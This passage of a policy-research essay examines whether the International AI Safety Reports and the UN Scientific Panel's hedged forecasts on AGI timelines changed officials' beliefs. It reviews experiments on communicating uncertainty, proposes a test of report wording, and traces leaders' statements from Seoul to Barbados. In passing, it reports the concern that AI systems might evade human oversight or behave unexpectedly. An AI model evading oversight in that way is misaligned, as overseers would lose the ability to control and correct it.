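Gustafson and Rice's second conclusion is too strong, because their table lists experiments from 1995 in which ranges made a source seem less expert, although more trustworthy. The table also has an apparent exception to the first conclusion, a 2006 study in which disagreement about electromagnetic fields improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. Many of the experiments were small, as Gustafson and Rice acknowledge, and counting significant results does not show how large the effects were.

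A newer analysis, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), averaged the effects instead and found almost no contrast between disagreement and technical uncertainty, such as a numerical range. Across 71 studies with 62,895 participants, disagreement lowered favourable attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations and technical uncertainty lowered them by 0.15. Neither affected credibility. The two reviews drew their categories differently, which may account for part of the conflict. Guo and colleagues counted some vague sentences ("it could be somewhat higher or lower") as technical uncertainty, but Gustafson and Rice put them with gaps in knowledge. Researchers also measure uncertainty inconsistently. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 different measures in 58 studies.

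"Negative" also has a special meaning in this research. Many of the experiments concern claims on which scientists largely agree, such as the safety of vaccines, so the researchers reasonably count it as harm when a news story that emphasises disagreement makes readers doubt a true claim. Experts on AI, however, did disagree about the pace of progress, so an official who became less sure of a timeline after reading about the dispute would have understood the report correctly.

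Whether a report describes a dispute or a range can still affect how readers react. Suppose a minister asks two experts when AGI will arrive. They might both say "some time between 2030 and 2060", or one might say 2030 and the other 2060. The earliest and latest dates are the same in both cases. But people tend to prefer ambiguity to conflict, according to a 1999 study by the psychologist Michael Smithson that Gustafson and Rice cite, so the minister would probably be more comfortable if the experts gave the same vague answer.

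Bengio's team described a dispute in the 2024 highlights but a range in the 2025 key findings. If Smithson's result applies here, officials would have found the 2025 wording easier to accept. But that wording also concealed the dispute, which would be a serious drawback.

Reporting how many experts are on each side may not solve the problem. In experiments by Aklin and Urpelainen with 3,331 people, participants read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Higher agreement increased support for the policy among people who already trusted scientists and reduced it among people who did not, perhaps because they saw near-unanimity as a sign of collusion. In a study of 338 students, reading that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed.

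Readers did not react this way to other subjects. A study of 945 people found that reading about both the benefits and the harms of nanotechnology, an emerging technology like AI, had no effect on beliefs or trust. Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested all four types of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*. Disagreement had some negative effects on readers of texts about climate change, but none on readers of texts about labels on genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. Nobody knows which of these subjects AI timelines most resemble, and the answer may change as AI becomes more partisan.

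### How officials revise their beliefs

Officials may read hedged forecasts differently from the public because they have more practice with expert advice and often have a position to defend. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 climate conference in Paris (COP21). Over half were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations.

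The experiment had three steps:

1. The policymakers gave probabilities for four ranges of global warming by 2100: under 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and over 4°C.
2. They saw forecasts from 30 climate models, all based on one assumed path for emissions.
3. They gave new probabilities, assuming that emissions followed that path.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, and another 61% moved towards them. Bosetti and colleagues measured the distance between the policymakers' probabilities and the models', where zero means they are identical. The average distance fell from 0.41 before the policymakers saw the forecasts to 0.32 afterwards, so they closed only about a fifth of the gap. A comparison group of business students, who had prepared for a simulated climate negotiation, started from similar beliefs and moved closer to the models.

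Officials may have had good reasons for changing their answers less. The first question left future emissions open and the second fixed them, so the two sets of answers were not strictly comparable. Some officials may have kept their own view of emissions in mind despite the instructions. Negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than other policymakers did, possibly because they did not want to depart from their country's position. In the first round, only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, and Bosetti and colleagues had to rescale the rest.

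The format of the forecasts affected how policymakers responded. One group saw the climate models' average and the range containing 90% of the estimates. A second group also saw the outliers, and a third saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw all the dots were more likely to move their estimates towards the forecasts, except for warming above 4°C. Showing the disagreement between models seems to have made the forecasts more persuasive, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish the individual forecasts of AI experts. But the format had no significant effect on the students, and the finding may not apply to forecasts from AI experts, who, unlike climate models, are people with reputations and rival theories.

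*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports a second set of experiments, run with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, on policymakers, practitioners and researchers in international development. Participants stated what they expected a development programme to achieve, then saw the results of studies of its effects. The policymakers began with higher expectations than the other groups and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

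Participants changed their minds more when the results were better than expected. They were also fairly insensitive to confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is. Vivalt treats this insensitivity as a separate bias in *Variance neglect*. If it extends to AI forecasts, a forecast of AGI in 2045, give or take five years, would influence an official nearly as much as a forecast of 2045 with a range from 2028 to 2100. The second forecast should change a confident reader's mind much less.

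In *How people update beliefs about climate change*, people who strongly believed in man-made warming revised their beliefs more after unexpectedly bad news than after good news, while people with weaker beliefs did the opposite. The study concludes that varied evidence may make a population more divided. This suggests that policymakers' attitudes to AGI affect how they respond to forecasts of it. An industry minister might hope for AGI soon, while a labour minister might dread it, and a report that describes both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration gives each of them something to respond to.

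### Predictions for readers of the AI assessments

| Experimental result | What it predicts for the AI assessments | Why the prediction might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readers pull probability words towards 50% | Officials overestimate outcomes that the writers consider very unlikely, and disagree widely about "possible" | Nobody has tested "possible" in this setting, and officials may read more carefully than volunteers |
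| Vague admissions lower trust in a number more than ranges do | "Considerable uncertainty" makes a compute projection less credible than a printed range would | The assessments usually attach the phrase to a description instead of a number |
| Readers mostly ignore the width of a range | Adding a plateau to the possible outcomes in 2026 changes few beliefs | Described scenarios are more memorable than the ends of a numerical range |
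| Readers prefer ambiguity to open conflict | Officials find the 2025 key finding more acceptable than the 2024 contrast between experts | The average effect of disagreement is very small |
| Policymakers give more weight to their own beliefs than to forecasts | Officials move a little towards the experts, and less if the text has no numbers | Climate negotiators knew their subject well, but AGI was new to many officials |
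| People respond unequally to good and bad news | Hopeful and worried officials move further apart after reading the same edition | Officials may have mixed feelings about AGI |

Only the fifth prediction rests on an experiment with officials from a large number of countries, and it fits the "muted" hypothesis better than the "moved" one. A serious reason it might fail is that the "moved" hypothesis is mainly about officials who have never thought about AGI, and they have no firm belief to protect.

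### A direct test of the wording

An experiment could settle much of this at modest cost. Participants would first estimate the chance that AI will match people at almost all cognitive tasks by 2030, 2040 and 2060. They would also guess how many AI researchers think this could happen by 2030, which would identify the people who did not know that experts were divided. The researchers would then assign each participant at random to one of five texts:

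- a description of general-purpose AI that does not mention future progress
- the 2024 highlight about two groups of experts
- the 2025 key finding about the range of possible progress
- the four scenarios from the 2026 edition
- the figures from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with the dates for both tasks and occupations.

Afterwards, participants would answer the first question again. Under the "moved" hypothesis, the 2024 text would raise sceptics' estimates, while under the "muted" hypothesis, only the survey figures would change anyone's estimate. The researchers should also compare the spread of answers in each group, because the average could stay the same if half the readers raised their estimates and half lowered them.

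The main difficulty is finding enough officials. A comparison of two groups needs about 15.7/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. For a small effect of 0.2, that is 392 per group, or nearly 2,000 people for all five texts. Fewer are needed if people are also asked about their beliefs before they read the text. If their answers before and after correlate at 0.7, about 200 people per group would be enough.

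It is easy to recruit a large sample from the public but hard to recruit one from officials. A sample the size of the one in Paris, split into two groups, could reliably detect an effect of about 0.27 if the correlation were the same. It would therefore make sense to test all five texts on the public, but only the neutral description and the 2024 highlight on officials. A second sample of officials could then be used to compare the highlight with the survey figures.

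Officials could also write two sentences about the pace of AI for their minister. Raters who did not know which text each official had read would record whether the sentences mentioned both sides of the dispute. If officials mostly passed on the side they already agreed with, this would be direct evidence of the selective quotation that the "muted" hypothesis predicts, even if their private estimates had changed.

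The researchers could also borrow a measure from *How Research Affects Policy*, in which Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied how much Brazilian municipal policymakers would pay to learn research findings. After reading that experts disagree about AI, officials could choose how much of a small budget to spend on seeing the experts' individual forecasts. The amount they spent would show whether they took the disagreement as a reason to find out more or as permission to stop thinking about AGI.

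## What officials said and did after the reports

Nobody has run this experiment on officials, so the best evidence about them is the public record: their speeches, the texts they agreed at summits and, in one case, the sources their staff gave for a claim. This record is much harder to interpret than an experiment, because officials rarely explain what changed their minds and AI was advancing quickly while they read about it.

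An official who read that experts disagreed about AGI timelines could still adopt one timeline, repeat the uncertainty, treat it as a reason to act early or to wait, or ignore the question.

### Four tests of influence

Four tests help to show whether a report had any part in what an official did:

- timing: whether the official's view changed after publication, and late enough for the findings to have reached them
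- citation: whether the official named the report
- wording: whether the official used a phrase or figure distinctive enough to have come from it
- own account: what the official or their staff gave as the basis for the view.

Timing is the weakest test of whether a report influenced policy. Bengio's team finished each full edition just before a summit, so anything governments agreed there came soon after a report. Other decisions were also likely to come soon after one, because Bengio's teams and the UN bodies published eight documents between May 2024 and September 2026, counting the Key Updates and the September brief. A policy announced on a random day between the interim report and the end of November 2026 had about a two-in-three chance of falling within three months after one of them.

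A citation is better evidence that a report influenced an official, though the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose 30% of officials whom a report influenced would name it in public, and 5% of the others would name it anyway to sound well informed. If an official had a 50% chance of having been influenced, a citation raises that chance to 86%, while the lack of one lowers it only to 42%. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever most influenced officials don't cite their sources, and ministers seldom cite sources in speeches.

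Similar wording suggests that a report influenced an official only if the shared phrase is unusual. An official who uses the phrase "evidence dilemma" probably got it from Bengio's team, directly or through an adviser, but words such as "uncertain" and "scenarios" could have come from many sources. An official's own account is the most direct evidence, though people may forget what persuaded them or prefer to name a respectable source.

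### Disagreement in the headlines

A busy official was more likely to see a news story about the interim report than to open the report itself. Landi (2024) wrote in the Independent story *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says* that experts did not agree on what AI could do, how it might develop or how likely the most extreme risks were. The story listed the risks and benefits but left out the range from slow to extremely rapid progress and the projections for computing power, so anyone who relied on it missed the details of the disagreement.

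The trade publication Computer Weekly also emphasized the disagreement, in an article titled *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. In the article, two people argued that uncertainty was a reason to act. Bengio cited the uncertainty of "future trajectories" as one reason for everyone to work together on the risks. Marietje Schaake, a policy director at Stanford University, acknowledged that much was unclear but still wanted public leaders to act.

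Two years later UN News, the UN's own news service, gave the opposite impression. *‘The science is here’* took its headline from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who welcomed the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report. The story listed as a finding that AI agents "will soon complete tasks" that take programmers days or weeks, but the panel had said this would happen if the recent trend continued. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, also warned in the story that AI can displace workers and widen inequality, and called these realities "independently verified". The panel, however, had listed the effect on jobs among the subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions.

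An official who followed only the news might therefore have thought that scientists disagreed in 2024 and had resolved their disagreement by 2026, although the reports changed much less than that.

### Seoul and the British government

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary who had commissioned the interim report, said it would play "a substantial role" in the discussions at Seoul, according to Landi. The summit opened on 21 May 2024, four days after the report's publication. Diplomats usually settle most of a summit text beforehand, so the published report came too late to shape much of it. But government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel had seen drafts, and the findings could have reached the negotiators through them.

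The wording of official statements also gives little evidence that the interim report influenced governments. In their closing statement, ministers at Seoul included AI that might evade human oversight among the possible severe risks, which resembles the report's discussion of loss of control. But governments had already warned of "unintended issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, before Bengio's team had written any of the report.

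The ministers treated the possibility of severe risks as a reason to start early. Without adopting a timeline, they agreed to work on thresholds beyond which an AI system would be too risky without extra safeguards. This is a sensible approach for people who disagree about timing, because a threshold depends on what a system can do, whatever the year, so an official who expected AGI in 2030 could sign alongside one who expected it in 2080.

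Britain then changed government, and its new ministers published their main plan for AI, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, on 13 January 2025. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out about two weeks later, so it can't have prompted the plan, although drafts or the interim report might have influenced it. In February the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change concerned which risks the institute should concentrate on, such as crime and national security, not when AGI would arrive.

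### The refusals in Paris

Bengio's team wrote the first full edition for the Paris summit of February 2025, so the summit should have been a good test of how officials would respond to it. About 60 governments and international bodies signed a statement there on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

The "muted" hypothesis predicts that ministers who don't want to act will point to the experts' disagreement. Neither the British nor the American government did. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, which suggests the government did not think the risks were remote. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and argued that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking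 off.

Vance assumed in his argument that AI would soon be very important. Bengio's team had presented rapid progress as a reason to prepare for risks, but an official can accept that forecast and conclude that governments should interfere less. Convincing every reader that AGI was near might therefore not have made them more cautious.

The US government ignored the report's account of the future in making this decision. An official from the US Department of Commerce had sat on the report's advisory panel, so the government could have known its contents. But the president who took office on 20 January had campaigned on a different approach to AI, which explains the refusal better than anything in the report, published nine days later.

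### Von der Leyen's date

One leader in Paris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, did mention a timeframe. She told the other leaders, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). The Commission proposes the EU's laws and budget.

In a May speech on the EU's next long-term budget (reprinted by EACCNY, a European-American business chamber in New York), von der Leyen recalled that during negotiations over the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Three months earlier, the wording had been the more hedged "some expect".

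The Paris speech is the clearest example in the record of a senior official adopting a short timeline. It came two weeks after an edition of the report in which Bengio's own note suggested that progress might accelerate, so without further information it would be easy to credit the report with influencing the official.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used freedom of information rules to ask the European Commission for the sources behind Ursula von der Leyen's comments on superintelligence. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that the Commission eventually pointed to statements by three company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The ICCL complained that these men had a financial interest in what they predicted.

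The list is good but not conclusive evidence. A critic of the Commission made it public, and staff who compile sources months after a speech may not find the ones the speechwriter used. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports the ICCL's objection that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in a Commission reply to a document request. If this was the same reply, someone may have been looking for support after the speech. Even so, staff who wanted a respectable source could have named an assessment by 96 experts, but they named company leaders instead. Either they did not think of the report or they saw that its range, from slow to extremely rapid progress, would not support "next year".

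Von der Leyen's argument for a more flexible budget also did not need the date. EU governments had fixed 90% of the current budget in advance, and the flexible part was worth less than 4%, which she called far too small when nobody knew what was coming. A wide range of possible timelines would have supported her case better than a single year, because if the Commission had known that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, it could have budgeted for that.

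More than 70 AI scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the remark. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in the following year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future," the spokesperson said, "it's preparing for different scenarios." Bengio's team later made a similar recommendation in the 2026 edition, but this is generic planning advice. The spokesperson's statement was also quite different from what von der Leyen had said in May.

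The critics were right that the forecast came from an interested party, but such forecasts can still be fairly accurate, and the critics may have been too confident in dismissing this one. "Approach human reasoning" is a much weaker claim than AGI, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

The expectation also appeared in policy. The Commission's AI Continent plan, quoted in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), anticipates "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence" from the next generation of models. Bengio's team mostly avoided the term "Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane, who helped to organise the opposition to von der Leyen's remark, found similar confidence in Germany, where the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that machines now surpassed people in intelligence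 and endorsed Huang in the same speech.

### Ministers in India

The India summit of February 2026 included a session on the new edition of the safety report, with Bengio and one government minister on the panel. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarizes and transcribes the session. Bengio opened by asking governments to accept the uncertainty and "collectively prepare for all plausible scenarios". When asked what had changed most since 2025, he named the growing independence of AI agents, which can work for hours or days with access to passwords and the internet.

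Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, compared the country's position in AI to its position in aviation. Singapore doesn't build aircraft, but it runs a busy airport, so it has to care about how other countries build and maintain them. Teo wanted standards and laws, but warned that poorly targeted rules would give citizens a false promise of protection.

None of this depends on when AGI will arrive, just as an airport needs safety rules whether aircraft improve slowly or quickly. Teo took the report's findings on cyberattacks as a reason to act and asked how much freedom governments should give their own AI agents, but did not say how soon AI might match people at most work. The British official on the panel, Adam Beaumont of the AI Security Institute, talked about testing models before and after release. The session summary covers agents, standards, insurance and national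 sovereignty, but contains no date for AGI.

Teo's main policy example was a law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone reports them. Singapore had introduced it the year before, so it could not have been a response to the 2026 edition, though a listener who didn't know the date could easily have thought it was.

Bengio suggested adding "policy options" to future editions, in which scientists would describe possible measures and their likely effects without choosing among them. This might help officials more than better wording about progress. A minister who reads that AI could stall or accelerate by 2030 still has to work out what to do in each case, and nobody in the session worked that out.

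In another speech at the summit, UN Secretary-General Guterres said that policy could not be based on guesswork, hype or disinformation, and he presented the UN Scientific Panel as the remedy (The Statesman, *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance*, 2026).

### From "many possible scenarios" to "do not wait"

The panel's co-chairs launched their preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres told governments "Do not wait" and concluded, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). He then left, out of respect for the panel's independence, and the co-chairs took over.

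According to a machine-made transcript from the United Nations, Maria Ressa then said that the pace of AI was accelerating, citing a very hard test on which the best score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. She added that forty scientists who have to agree do not move towards the most alarming claim, so governments should treat the report's findings as "the floor of our concern".

Bengio brought up disagreement about the future only when a South African reporter asked how urgent the situation was. He said that the report "really hammers" the uncertainty about how AI will develop. He said some researchers thought progress had reached a plateau. He saw no evidence of that, but said companies could still "hit a wall" the following month. Others thought exponential progress had a good chance of continuing, and some people in the companies thought AI might be able to improve itself within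 18 months or two years. Bengio called himself agnostic and advised decision-makers to choose policies that would work in any of these cases.

This was a much better account of the dispute than the report's, which set out a single path without dates, and an official who watched the briefing would have understood the disagreement better than one who studied the report. Bengio also told Reuters that economists usually disagree about AI because they have different expectations of where the technology will be in a few years, which a footnote in the panel's report comes close to denying.

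Ten reporters asked questions, and none asked when AGI might arrive. Several wanted recommendations, which the panel's mandate did not allow.

Guterres told delegates in Geneva that "the science carries three warnings" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). His warning about speed concerned how quickly people had adopted AI, rather than how fast it would advance. He said the internet had taken 15 years to reach a billion people and AI had taken two. He added that AI systems were acting with less and less human oversight, but did not say that experts disagreed about what would come next.

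He did suggest a deadline, saying that people alive today might be "the last generation" able to set the terms on which humanity and machines coexist, and that the opportunity would not last long. His warning makes sense only if something very important will happen within a few decades at most. But he gave neither a date nor a source, and the panel's findings include no such deadline.

Guterres used the report as a reason to act early and left out the uncertainty. He cited it, which meets the citation test, but he would have done so anyway, since he had championed the panel and was opening a meeting designed to discuss its work. He also reminded delegates that he had called AI a game changer in his first speech to the General Assembly in 2017. He is not a good example of an official whom the assessments moved, because he was already concerned nine years earlier.

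The delegates might be better examples, since the "moved" hypothesis is mainly about newcomers. In November, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion of AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But other subjects seem to have interested these newcomers more. Bengio recalled that when the co-chairs met the General Assembly in June, member states asked many questions about unequal access to AI, concentrated power and sovereignty. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) lists similar themes for Geneva, where delegations from 163 countries discussed global divides, skills and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children.

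The meeting provides little evidence of what delegates believed about AGI, because they had little occasion to state their views. The dialogue was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online, so there was no vote or binding text that might have shown a change in belief.

The EU endorsed the process. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, wrote in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) that the dialogue would have to rest on "a credible, independent scientific baseline". An official can support that without accepting any particular finding.

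Ressa had predicted some of this at the launch, saying that "careful, hedged, evidence-based warnings are quiet by nature" and lose to louder ones. UN News repeated the day's simplest message, "do not wait", but left out Bengio's description of a possible plateau.

### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent oversight. The proposal covers shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency, and help for countries that can't afford them.

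Guterres had already said much of this in Geneva, where he asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he repeated both requests almost word for word at the Security Council on 24 November and praised the panel for giving all countries the same evidence to work from. The one-year deadline is therefore the part that most needs explaining.

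Guterres did not forecast when AGI would arrive. His deadline could reflect a belief that AI will soon be much more dangerous, or simply the UN's schedule and his own. The next Global Dialogue will take place in New York in 2027, which is a natural date for governments to present something. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so November was nearly his last chance to set the UN a goal.

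EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the UN chief's reasons included the panel's finding that safeguards were trailing AI's capabilities, recent outages and cyberattacks, and AI developers' warnings of risks to humanity's existence. According to allAfrica, he described how developers were sounding the alarm and how AI systems had behaved in ways they did not always expect, then said that governments had a responsibility to take "those warnings" seriously.

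This is the strongest evidence that a report had some influence, because Guterres cited a specific finding to support a specific request. But the finding was about safeguards and would justify a framework at almost any speed of progress. He used it to argue for acting early, without adopting a timeline or relaying the experts' disagreement.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went further than Guterres in wanting governments to buy an AI company's models only if they could cut them off in an emergency. As with a threshold, officials can take this precaution without agreeing on when they will need it.

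### What else could have changed officials' minds

The assessments had a lot of competition. Here are the main cases, with the likeliest alternative to the reports as an explanation:

| Case | What officials did with the forecasts | Named an assessment? | Likeliest alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Prepared early, without a timeline | Yes, Donelan before the summit | Concerns already agreed at Bletchley |
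| American and British refusals, February 2025 | Ignored them | Not among the reasons given | A new American president; British concerns about security |
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | Adopted a short timeline | No | Statements by company leaders |
| Teo, February 2026 | Prepared for present risks, without a timeline | Yes | Harms Singapore had already legislated against |
| Guterres in Geneva, July 2026 | Urged early action and left out the disagreement | Yes | His earlier concern about AI |
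| Guterres in Barbados, November 2026 | Urged early action, with a deadline for governments | Yes | Cyberattacks, developers' warnings and the UN calendar |

No official in the table gave expert disagreement as a reason to wait. This is some evidence against the "muted" hypothesis, but officials who want to wait have little reason to make a speech about it. If a ministry shelved a proposal because experts were divided, a summit text would not mention it.

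New AI systems are a serious alternative explanation for what officials did after a report, because they can influence both the report and the officials. The break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the UN Scientific Panel's September brief, could also have alarmed a minister who never saw the brief. If that minister called for stricter rules in October, the call would have come after the brief but might not have been a result of it. To show that the brief mattered, a researcher would need to find that officials who read it changed their positions more than similar officials who knew only about the break-in.

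Governments were also dealing with models directly, so officials had evidence of the models' power besides the scientific assessments. In June 2026 the American authorities made Anthropic block access to its latest models over national security concerns. That week, von der Leyen told the G7 leaders, with Amodei present, that Europe and the United States needed to be strong partners in AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*.

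Bengio had kept AI companies out of the report's drafting in 2024, but their leaders could still reach its readers, and they had time with heads of government that the scientists mostly lacked. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how the G7 brought AI executives to meet its leaders at Évian. ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reports that after a roundtable with the executives, von der Leyen wrote that AI was developing exponentially. Bengio's team had written about exponential trends the previous October, so she could have taken the word from the team, from the executives, or from neither.

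The executives' presence doesn't show that they told leaders what to think, and they disagreed among themselves. By November, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX wanted AI development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September, President Trump had brought several top executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. Leaders who listened to the industry could therefore choose the view they preferred, as could readers of the assessments.

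General interest in AI was growing too. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Over the same nine years, AI went from a specialist subject to a product with more than a billion weekly users. Most of those leaders would probably have mentioned AI without the assessments, and they could worry about faked videos or children's safety without having any view on AGI.

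The European case shows that a missing citation is weak evidence that an official did not use a source. Von der Leyen's budget speech named no source for "next year", and the public learned where the date came from only months later, through a formal request. Other ministers may have relied on Bengio's reports without saying so, through a briefing note or a conversation with their country's nominee. Researchers could make similar requests to the governments that nominated experts for the briefings that ministers received before each summit. These would show whether civil servants passed on both sides of the dispute, one side, or neither.
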